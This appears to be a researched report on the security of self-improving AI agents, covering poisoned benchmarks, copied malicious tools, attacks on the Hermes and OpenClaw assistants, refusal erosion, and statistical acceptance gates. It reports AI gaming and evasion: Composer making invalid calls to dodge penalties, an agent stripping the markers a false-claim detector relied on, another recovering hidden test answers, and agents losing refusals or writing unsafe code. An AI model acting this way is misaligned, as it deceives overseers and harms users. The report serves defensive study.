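The owner of a contaminated agent might replace the poisoned benchmark with a better one and let the agent keep improving itself. To test this case, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and continued its evolution for four to ten more rounds on four different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were vulnerable afterwards.

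| Benchmark used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt (Qwen3.5) | SICA (Qwen3.5) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect because deleting the harmful tool or instruction would not have raised the score. A program that skips the certificate check passes these tasks just as well as one that performs it.

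The failure of the security benchmark is more worrying, because a careful owner might choose one. It included a task that tested for this exact flaw, but the task did not mention HTTPS or contain a web address, the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. The agent passed this task about half the time without using the flawed tool or instruction, so there was little pressure to remove it. When the agent later met ordinary tasks that contained the cues, it wrote vulnerable code again. A good result on a general security test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised.

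Only the tasks that the researchers wrote with full knowledge of the attack made a large difference, and even these did not always remove it completely. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent wrote itself a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes still used it. SICA's agent limited its harmful instruction to tasks that explicitly involved unverified certificates. All its new solutions were safe, but part of the original instruction remained. Hyperagents deleted the instruction altogether. An owner who did not know what the attacker had planted could not have written these tasks.

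Thompson's compiler put the flaw back into each new copy. In these agents, the flaw survived only because each version inherited its parent's tools and instructions and nothing pushed it to discard them. This difference should help defenders, because an engineer who found the harmful text could simply delete it.

Deletion is harder when agents copy from one another. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, studied coding agents that look through a shared library of tools and write new ones modelled on what they find. The library contained 232 ordinary tools and eight malicious ones. None of the agents ran the planted tools, but with each of six models they copied the harmful code into new tools of their own, in 20% to 42% of 153 software tasks. The rate is the product of two others:

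share of tasks that add a malicious tool = share in which the agent sees one × share of those in which it copies one

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that copied most, this is 0.784 × 0.533 ≈ 0.418.

The researchers then removed the eight planted tools and ran five more rounds, replacing half of the library with newly written tools each time. The infection continued with three of the six models. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it grew until 68% of tasks added another malicious tool. Qwen's copies were general enough to turn up in unrelated tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection collapsed immediately. DeepSeek's copies were so specific to one task that the search never offered them for another, which made the first factor zero.

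The experiment's design made copying likely because the agents had to write a tool for every task and could read the existing tools but not run them. A short warning in the agents' instructions also cut the rate to 6.7% or less. Still, this is closer to Thompson's compiler than the certificate flaw was, because the agents themselves reproduced the harmful code. Removing a malicious tool from a marketplace does not remove the copies that agents have already written under other names.

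### How far can the wider attack map be trusted?

Each experiment so far follows one route into an agent. Lin and colleagues tried to map all the routes in a grid of 25 cells. The rows are five parts of a system: the model, its memory and prompts, its tools, its own design, and the wider population of agents it shares knowledge with. The columns are five stages of change: setting the agent up, proposing a change, evaluating it, saving it, and using the changed agent. For example, a planted document that leads an agent to write a harmful tool belongs in the cell where the "tools" row meets the "proposing a change" column.

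The grid makes a good checklist because an assessor can check which control covers each cell and find those with none. The severity ratings are less useful. The researchers rate 17 cells as critical, meaning no effective defence exists, 7 as high, and only one as partly protected. They give no scoring method, so the ratings are best read as expert opinion. Their labels are also inconsistent. The text describes three levels and the colour-coded version of the grid has five, so the row for an agent's own design is "critical" in one place and "catastrophic" in another.

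Their tests of two popular open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, provide firmer evidence. Every few turns, Hermes reviews its conversations in the background and writes new tools from what it finds, without asking anyone. OpenClaw stores what it learns as data that cannot run, and it asks the user before adding a new capability. The researchers ran both assistants on GPT-5 and tried each of 40 test payloads three times. Ten payloads targeted the system's integrity, ten its confidentiality, ten its availability and ten its privacy.

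| Route into the assistant | Result for the 40 payloads |
|---|---|
| Hermes writes the tool itself after a background review | All 40 persisted |
| Someone installs the tool in Hermes and a scanner checks it | The scanner blocked 1 |
| OpenClaw receives the same content | All 40 waited for the user's approval |

The scanner blocked only one payload, which was on the installation route. The paper's summary incorrectly gives a 2.5% block rate for the self-evolution route. The scanner never ran on tools that Hermes wrote for itself, because Hermes leaves it off for them by default. Hermes's developers could turn it on, but the installation results suggest this would achieve little. In one case, a hidden instruction to send out credentials became a function that appeared to check whether a login token was valid, and the scanner missed it.

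"Persisted" means that Hermes saved the result as a lasting tool, not necessarily that an attacker gained anything. In one of the privacy tests, a user confided that work was stressful, and Hermes turned the conversation into a tool that looks for signs of emotional distress. That is a serious privacy problem, but it can happen without an attacker. OpenClaw's perfect result also depends on its users, because the 40 payloads were still waiting for their decision. Lin and colleagues did not test how many people would have approved a harmless-looking tool.

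Some of the paper's other numbers conflict. It counts four cells exposed by Hermes's design in one place and seven in another, against two for OpenClaw, so it puts Hermes's exposure at both twice and 3.5 times OpenClaw's. Its conclusion reports that the scanner blocked five of eight payloads, which does not match the main experiment. These errors are a reason to ignore the ratios, but they do not undermine the central result, which occurred because Hermes saved its own tools without asking a person or running its scanner. The result also makes the "no effective defence" ratings look too pessimistic, since an approval step at least kept every payload from taking effect automatically.

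### When is a compromise over?

Many defences rely on what Lin and colleagues call the session-scope assumption, that an attack ends when the session does. This is reasonable for an agent with a frozen model and no lasting memory. If a malicious web page misleads such an agent, its owner can close the session and start again with the original agent. But if an attack leads a self-modifying agent to save a tool or rewrite its instructions, the agent will load them again when it restarts, even though the attacker's words are no longer in the conversation.

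A standard therefore has to define what it means by a reset. Restoring a "known good state", as ETSI recommends, goes further than a restart, because it returns the agent's saved files and weights to an earlier version. Even this may not be enough for an agent that improves itself. Every attack in Roesner and Kohno's experiments began with a clean agent. When they ran a successful combination of system and model twice on the certificate tasks, the flaw developed both times. In those runs of SICA and Hyperagents, it appeared within three rounds. An owner who restored the original agent and let it practise on the same tasks could expect the flaw to come back.

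The owner also has to find and remove whatever taught the agent the flaw. This is hard if nobody recorded which benchmarks, documents and shared tools influenced each change. Benchmarks shape a self-improving agent as well as measure it, but they are especially easy to overlook because developers tend to think of them only as measurements. The agent's bill of materials should list its benchmarks, with their versions and sources, alongside its models and tools.

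Later versions need checking too. In a system that keeps an archive of agents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a contaminated agent may have descendants on several branches by the time anyone notices. Restoring one agent does not fix the others. If the archive records each agent's parent, the owner can at least find all the descendants and withdraw them.

Restoring a coding agent does not repair the software it has already written. If a contaminated agent spent a month building programs for customers, those programs would still skip certificate checks after the agent was restored. Roesner and Kohno knew of no production software written by the three systems. If there had been any, they say, they would have had to consider notifying everyone whose systems a contaminated agent might have helped to build. A security standard could require the agent's developer to notify those people and to keep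 records of which version of the agent wrote which code.

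## Can a self-changing agent become less secure with no attacker?

Yes, agents in several experiments became more willing to carry out harmful requests, or wrote themselves unsafe tools, although nobody had tampered with their training, tasks or memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this "misevolution", meaning that an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm. Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agent can learn to raise its score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, and its tools and memories can accumulate weaknesses that nobody reviews.

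An attacker can still benefit from the change afterwards without having caused it. For example, a criminal can more easily get malicious software from an agent that has stopped refusing to write it.

### Agents before and after they changed themselves

Shao and colleagues measured the safety of existing self-improving systems before and after the systems changed themselves. Several of the tests used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

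| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, four Qwen2.5 models | Safe answers to about 21,000 harmful prompts | 73.4–82.1% | 67.7–72.7% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Refusals of malicious code requests | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, a 7B model that operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
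| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | AgentNet's memory method, seven models | Harmful choices in 40 customer cases | 0% | 71.8% on average |
| Tools | Eight models that write and reuse tools | Unsafe handling of 25 later tasks | Not measured | 65.5% on average |
| Harness code | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

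The SE-Agent result is striking because the model started out refusing almost everything and its weights never changed. It only read strategies it had distilled from three rounds of ordinary software repair. Its success rate at producing malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, but its refusal rate fell by more than that, so many of the attempts it no longer refused still failed.

Other rows are weaker evidence. The Absolute-Zero models were base models without the safety training that chat products normally receive, so they had less safe behavior to lose. For the AgentNet row, the researchers wrote the memories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the result shows what such memories can do but not how often they arise. The tools row has no "before" figure. It shows that agents store and reuse unsafe tools, but not that they handle these tasks worse than an agent that writes fresh code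 each time. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for this test, but that was the result for the worst of the eight models.

### Why training for usefulness can weaken refusals

Training a model on a new skill adjusts the same weights that its refusals depend on, and neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new.

In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding puzzles, solves them and receives a reward when a Python program confirms the answer. Shao and colleagues found that the model's safety declined even when this self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, the decline was gradual, with no single bad update for a developer to find and reverse. After training, SEAgent tried to add a frightening picture to a video meant to scare viewers, which it had refused to do before. It also stopped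 avoiding phishing websites, though it completed fewer unsafe tasks in the CAPTCHA category.

Researchers disagree about what breaks inside the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations: safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights, or the model may revert towards what it learned in its much larger initial training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can recover. Shao and colleagues achieved only a partial recovery with extra safety training, which raised one model's rate of safe answers on a smaller test from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it had before it trained itself.

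The type of training also matters. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared two methods on Qwen2.5 models. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 24.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check, such as a correct sum or working code, lowered it by 3.2 points. Their theory limits how far the second method can move safety:

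|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g / β)

For each way the original model might answer, s is the chance that the answer is safe and g is the chance that it earns the reward. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. E is an average over the original model's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether training favours safe answers. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

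That condition is plausible for arithmetic but less so for code, because a reward for working programs may favour writing a program over refusing. This could explain why Absolute-Zero's models lost their refusals even though software also checked their answers, but neither paper tested this explanation.

The average reported by Cho and colleagues also combines very different results for individual models. On their biggest test set, after training with checkable rewards, the share of harmful responses fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for a maths model with 7 billion weights, but rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for a chat model with 32 billion. Two versions of that chat model trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Checkable rewards therefore seem to do much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but a developer who uses them still has to test refusals after each update. The result also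 provides little evidence about Composer, whose rewards come from customers' reactions, which software cannot check in the same way.

### Exploiting flaws in the score

An evaluator measures a proxy for what the developer wants, and training will exploit any gap between the two. This is called reward hacking, and it happened with Cursor's Composer.

Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. (Cursor has not published the real values.) If Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 it gets for an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this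 by counting those calls as failures.

The other case was harder to correct. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because it wants the model to ask them when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

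Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users object and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is convincing for broken calls and needless questions, which users notice quickly, but much less so for security. A program that skips a certificate check works normally, so the user keeps the code and the training pipeline records a success.

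Other systems have interfered with the evaluation more directly. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims, such as an agent saying it had run tests when it had not. One agent removed the markers that the detector used to catch those claims. In a run of Hyperagents, the model recovered hidden test answers. Both cases are reasons to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach.

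An agent can also learn to chase a score through its memory alone. Shao and colleagues built a case in which a medical agent's notes linked reassurance with good ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was behaving much less safely because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Monthly tests could easily miss such a sudden change.

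AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of an agent's steps, produced the same effect with a workflow that would have looked harmless to a reviewer. The workflow generated three answers and selected the best. For malicious requests, the selection step sometimes chose the most complete answer, such as a program that actually contacted an attacker's server, over one that only printed a message saying it had.

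### Weaknesses that build up in tools and memories

A tool that is safe in the task that prompted it can be unsafe in a later one. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent may save a tool for this. If the tool does not check file paths, a later archive containing a path that leads outside the folder could overwrite a system file. This is a well-known vulnerability, and the agent will reuse the tool that contains it.

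An agent's memories can also make it less safe, because they mostly record how to finish tasks and rarely when to stop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models collect notes from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With the notes, all seven models complied more often on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase came from the notes themselves, not just the longer prompt. In a second experiment, GPT-4o complied with 51% of the requests when it had notes and 38% when it had other text of the same length. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

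*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulated personal assistant. Agents that changed themselves completed more of the later tasks than unchanged agents did (47.2% against 35.7%), but they had safety failures in 43.9% of them, while the unchanged agents had none. That comparison is unfair because the researchers searched for cases where only the changed agent failed. Across every task the search tried, the changed agents had safety failures in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed on 514 tasks and only the unchanged agent failed on 242, so self-modification made about twice as many cases less safe as it made safer.

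Tools were the worst source of failures in SEABench. One tool should have hidden private details by default but did so only when the agent set that option. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. With the one model they tested, it stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed memories or instructions, but only 55% of those caused by tools, because the reasoning can look normal when the flaw is inside the tool.

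Agents may also fail to store lessons that would help. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three coding agents the security tests their code had failed, and the agents fixed the flaw in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, they wrote the same type of flaw 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the failure. The agents' memory features were on, but no agent had saved the fix.

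### How much of the Oxford forecast has happened?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described three ways its imaginary CodeBot could drift after passing its tests. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Scenario | What researchers have observed | What is still conjecture in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal erosion: the model refuses less often | Refusals fell in laboratory agents that changed their weights, memory or harness | Users who object to refusals teach a commercial product to give in |
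| Capability drift: the model gains abilities that nobody tested | Self-changing agents gain general skill, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did | A coding assistant learns to exploit software flaws from its customers' conversations |
| Learned recognition of tests: the model behaves better when tested | Some frozen models can tell that they are in a test, as Anthropic reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | A model learns from live use to be more cautious in tests than with customers |

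The evidence is strongest for refusal erosion, although the laboratory agents lost their refusals by practising tasks, not by giving in to persistent users. Cursor is well placed to check whether the same thing happens in a product, but Jackson and colleagues do not report Composer's refusal rates.

### What happens when security is part of the score

Self-changing agents do not inevitably become less secure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats drift as a possible result of selecting changes without the relevant safety constraints, and does not assume that usefulness and safety conflict. Guo and colleagues test this with PRECEPT, a system that includes security when selecting changes. Each coding agent reads a library of written security principles, which software revises after the agent fails. The software keeps a revision only if new runs suggest that it helps and the share of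 working code stays within about three percentage points of the agent's share without the library.

On new types of task, the share of working code that was also secure rose from 79.7–81.9% to 97.1–98.5%, depending on the agent. Only about half of the agents' code worked in either case, but the improvement did not come from writing less working code. In a shorter run without the acceptance rule, 90.0% of the working code was secure, compared with 96.4% with the rule.

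Checking an agent's saved skills can help too. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned from a mix of harmless and malicious tasks. Its safeguard removes or narrows unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill, and considers the skill's risk when the agent looks it up again. Harm in later sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents also completed less useful work. A second version, which replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair, kept most of the safety benefit and reduced usefulness by at most 1.3 points. Crude methods can reduce usefulness more. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals in an agent's memory, the agent resisted harmful requests better but also began refusing harmless ones.

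A security score can itself have loopholes. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Bui (2026) trained models with several kinds of security reward. All the models learned to score well on their own reward, but those trained on code scanners or learned judges did worse on separate tests than those trained on feedback from running the code. A developer therefore needs security tests that are kept out of the agent's training.

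The gains may not carry over to larger projects either. When Guo and colleagues tried PRECEPT on features for real software repositories, only 10.5–13.5% of the working code was secure, and no version of the library made a significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement, but it provides no evidence that an agent that learns security from short exercises will apply it to a whole codebase.

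## Can a change be shown to be safe before it is adopted?

A change's safety can be only partly shown before the change is adopted. A proof can establish that a piece of code has a narrow, exactly stated property, and a statistical test can limit the chance of accepting a change that does badly on a chosen measure. Neither can show that a changed agent is secure in general, because each covers only the property or measure that someone chose to check.

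### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*) has the strictest acceptance gate anyone has proposed. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches through pairs of possible rewrites and possible proofs until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof search program.

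Utility is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is an average over the ways the outside world might respond. If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search for rewrites, so it must prove that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. It also can't adopt an easier goal unless it can prove that doing so is useful by its present goal.

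Every proof starts from axioms, which describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and the environment. An engineer can describe the hardware and software exactly. But a coding agent's environment includes customers, other companies' websites and attackers, and nobody can write reliable axioms about what they will do. Automated provers are much better at finding proofs than they were in 2003, but this doesn't help engineers find true axioms.

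The proof also covers only what the utility formula counts. If the formula counts finished tasks, deleting a slow permission check could be a provably useful rewrite. To prove security, a developer has to include it in the formula, but many important properties are hard to define, such as "skips the certificate check only when that is legitimate."

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. One such question is whether a tool ever sends customer records outside the company. A developer therefore can't build a scanner that answers this correctly for every tool an agent might write.

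A scanner can still be useful if it sometimes returns "unknown". A gate that accepts a tool only with a proof that the tool is safe will reject some safe tools, but it doesn't have to decide the difficult cases. Schmidhuber responds to Rice's theorem in much the same way, saying that the machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

Rice's theorem also permits proofs about particular programs. The archive-unpacking tool, for example, did not check file paths. An engineer could prove that a corrected version never writes outside the chosen folder, whatever archive it receives, provided the operating system works as documented. The proof would not show that the tool keeps the archive's contents private. Checking a finished proof is quick, so the agent could do the hard work of finding the proof, and a small program outside the agent could check it.

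Some useful proofs do not involve the model's weights. If an engineer proves that the harness blocks every network address not on an approved list, whatever text the model produces, the proof remains valid after any amount of retraining. It stops applying once the agent edits the blocking code.

### Can a system prove that its successor is trustworthy?

Suppose an agent accepts a successor only after proving that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor, in turn, acts only when it has proved an action safe. The first agent cannot check those actions in advance, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. The first agent therefore needs a general principle that any action the successor can prove safe is in fact safe.

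When an agent and its successor use the same proof system, the agent is trying to prove that its own proof system is reliable. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can do this. Such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, so it can't prove this for all statements. An agent could instead approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

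In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways to avoid it but concluded that they had only partly dealt with the underlying puzzles. "Tiling" is their word for a design that repeats from one generation to the next.

The obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, an observation that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit to Stuart Armstrong. They prove that one kind of idealised agent, which always does what it would have committed to before it knew what situation it would face, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result assumes that outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour and not on how it is built. For the more realistic of the two versions they study, it also assumes that the agent's separate decisions do not work against each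 other. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the result depends mainly on the second assumption, and they say that such theorems are still a long way from practical advice. An assessor also needs a different kind of result, because showing that an agent has no reason to change itself does not show that the changes it does make are harmless.

Löb's theorem matters less for the agents in use today than its reputation suggests. The difficulty arises when a system may replace its own verifier, and a standard could forbid that. The theorem does not prevent a proof that a given successor never writes outside a given folder, and it causes no trouble when every version must satisfy the same checker, which people keep outside the agent and trust for their own reasons. None of the self-changing systems described so far accepts changes by proof; they run tests, which can mislead in other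 ways.

### Why repeated testing lets bad changes through

A test with a 5% error rate lets through one unacceptable change in 20, on average. That may be tolerable for a product with two releases a year. If an agent proposes 20 unacceptable changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 such changes, it is more than 99%. Composer's training cycle could produce 20 checkpoints in just over four days, though most of them might be acceptable.

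A developer can also nearly double the chance of passing a bad change by rerunning a failed test with new cases and reporting only the second result. Watching the results come in and stopping as soon as they look good enough is a less obvious form of retrying. If a change is exactly at the limit of what is acceptable, an ordinary 5% test checked after every trial will eventually make it look better than the limit.

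A system that tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score will often pick one that scored well by luck. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the usual ways of searching for better harnesses all select on measured scores, so the revisions they accept can overfit the tests or remove abilities the agent already had.

### A test that can stop at any time

An anytime-valid test stays within its stated error rate even if the tester checks the results after every trial and stops at any point. The tester starts with a score of one, multiplies it after each trial by a factor that depends on the result, and accepts the change if the score ever reaches a fixed threshold. The factors are chosen so that the score is not expected to grow if the change is unsafe.

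Suppose a developer will reject any change that makes an agent act unsafely in at least 2% of trials, and hopes that the true rate is about 0.5%. A safe trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the evidence by

0.995 / 0.98 ≈ 1.0153

An unsafe trial is four times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the evidence by

0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995 / 0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the tester loses on average. A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. If the developer accepts a change only when the tester reaches 20 units, a change with a rate of 2% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test runs.

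With no unsafe actions, the evidence reaches 20 after 198 trials. Each unsafe action divides the evidence by four, and it takes about 91 more safe trials to recover the loss. An ordinary fixed-size test that allowed no failures would need only 149 trials, 49 fewer, but one unsafe action would end it, whereas this test can continue.

Good changes often need more than 198 trials to pass. An agent that acts unsafely 0.5% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 198 trials without a failure, and on average it needs about 370 trials to pass. An agent with a true rate of 1.5% meets the developer's limit but will probably never pass, because at true rates above about 1.1% the evidence tends to shrink as trials continue. The hoped-for rate of 0.5% therefore matters almost as much as the 2% limit, and the developer should record both before the test begins.

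### Sharing one error budget across many changes

The 5% limit in this example applies to one change. To limit the chance of ever accepting a bad one, the developer can divide the 5% among all the changes the agent will make. The shares must add up to no more than 5%, even if nobody knows how many changes there will be. One schedule gives the *k*th change

αₖ = 0.05 × 6 / (π²k²)

These shares shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to exactly 5%. The kth change needs evidence of 1/αₖ. The table continues the example, taking 1,750 changes as roughly a year of Composer's checkpoints.

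| Change | Share of the error budget | Evidence needed | Trials needed if none is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 33 | 230 |
| 10th | 0.0304% | 3,290 | 534 |
| 100th | 0.000304% | about 329,000 | 837 |
| 1,750th | about 0.000001% | about 101 million | 1,214 |

The required evidence grows enormously, but the number of trials needed does not, because each safe trial multiplies the evidence already collected. A company that can run a thousand automated trials in a few hours could keep meeting the requirement for years, but a company whose trials each need an expert or an hour of computing could not.

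The count has to include every change the developer tests, whether or not it passes. A developer who restarted the count each quarter would get a fresh 5% each time. The schedule that divides the 5% among the tests also needs checking. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) shows that one natural-looking formula allocates 1.69 times the intended budget, which would turn a promised 5% into about 8.5% without any visible error.

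### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a budget of this kind. The system freezes the proposed change, reserves its share of the budget, and only then collects new test results comparing it with the current version. The change takes effect if the evidence reaches the threshold. If the tests are valid and the goal stays the same, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays below the chosen limit. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no access to the test code or the budget records.

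One test of the method used a small program for calculating areas under curves, where the true effect of every change was known. When a quick screening on eight tasks decided which changes to accept, 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the full method, no runs did, and the program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The full method required almost nine times as many test comparisons. A confirmation test with a 5% limit per change and no shared budget did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons. Under a stricter definition of success, even the quick screening accepted no changes that failed to bring an improvement.

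In a second set of simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless but harmless changes, and it also rejected more useful changes. By the tenth change, a modest improvement had a 4.6% chance of passing within 512 observations, compared with 28.7% under the ordinary 5% test. The shared budget is therefore easier to justify for security, where one bad change can do serious harm, than for performance.

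An image-recognition experiment shows why the second set of tests matters. The system trained a classifier, proposed a change to its training, and accepted the result after accuracy on the confirmation images rose by 11.9 percentage points. The next proposal scored 0.4 points higher than the current version on the images used to choose it. But in 25,000 confirmation comparisons, only the new version was right 401 times and only the current version was right 405 times, so the system kept the current version.

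Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with four hours of training. But these were only two decisions about one classifier. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of their earlier results as certified, because the published bounds did not support the acceptances. An assessor should therefore ask for the test records behind a certificate.

### SEA: a gate for an agent's own edits

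SEA, which JPMorgan Chase researcher Sengupta described in July 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to apply these methods to language-model agents. The base model stays frozen, and a small adapter sits on top of it. In the reported experiments, the adapter only learns which of several short strategy instructions to give the model. The agent can also edit its harness. A separate layer of controllers decides which changes to keep and records each decision, with the error budget it used, as a "certificate".

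When the agent proposes an edit to its harness, SEA's gate runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks with the same random settings. It accepts the edit if

(lower bound on the gain) − ε × W ≥ −tolerance

W measures how far the edit moved the distribution of scores, and ε is an estimate of how strongly the agent's own changes affect the conditions in which it works. Any tolerance above zero lets through edits that may be slightly harmful, and the harm can add up over many rounds.

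SEA's overall guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. Other researchers have proved that each statistical tool works on its own, but they assumed that the tasks and evaluator do not depend on the system under test. A self-changing agent breaks that assumption, because its edits affect the data it later learns from and the tests it faces. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the combined system keeps its guarantees. Nobody can measure ε reliably while the agent runs, so the developer has to choose a value.

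The experiments do not settle the question either. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The results below are from one run per row, using GPT-5.5 with reasoning mode off.

| Configuration | Tasks solved out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Agent without SEA | 28 |
| SEA's surrounding software, with all its algorithms off | 29 |
| Main SEA configuration, without the gate for harness edits | 34 |
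| The gate for harness edits on its own | 36 |

The main runs left out the gate because it took about 90 minutes per round, compared with seven for the other scheduled controllers combined. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the score of 36 came from the same configuration that scored 29 in the second row. If chance can change the score by seven tasks, the five-task gain from the main configuration is weak evidence that SEA helps. A second model, GLM 5.2, gained four tasks, also in a single run.

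A test set of 52 tasks could hardly certify a gain of five. With the simplest fixed-size test that Wu and colleagues describe, an agent would have to improve by about 34 percentage points to pass at the 5% level. Solving five more tasks is a gain of less than 10 points, and certifying that would take about 650 tasks, more than the 500 in the whole benchmark. Sharper statistical tests would need fewer tasks, but agent tasks are slower and more expensive to run than image classification.

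A simpler gate inside SEA did reject a plausible but ineffective fix. About half of the proposed code edits were failing to apply, and the obvious remedy was to strip out formatting marks that the model had copied by accident. SEA tested this remedy on 34 recorded failures and did not adopt it because it fixed none of them.

All these gates measure only how well the agent repairs software, so an edit that weakened its security could still pass.

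### When a gate accepts nothing

SEA's gate may have accepted no edits because the agent proposed no good ones or because the evidence was too weak to justify approving them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to distinguish these explanations by estimating how often the agent proposes a change that deserves to pass. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing such a change, even a perfect gate has only a 64% chance of finding one in 20 attempts.

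They also propose a rule to stop an agent from getting better at tasks it used to fail while getting worse at the others. It limits the average change on tasks the agent already handles, and requires

G > (1 − Z) × δ

G is how much the improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall score, Z is the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and δ is the largest average change allowed on the rest. If the agent fails 30% of tasks and δ is 5 points, G must exceed 3.5 points (70% of 5), so performance on the failed tasks must rise by nearly 12 points on average, plus a margin for measurement error.

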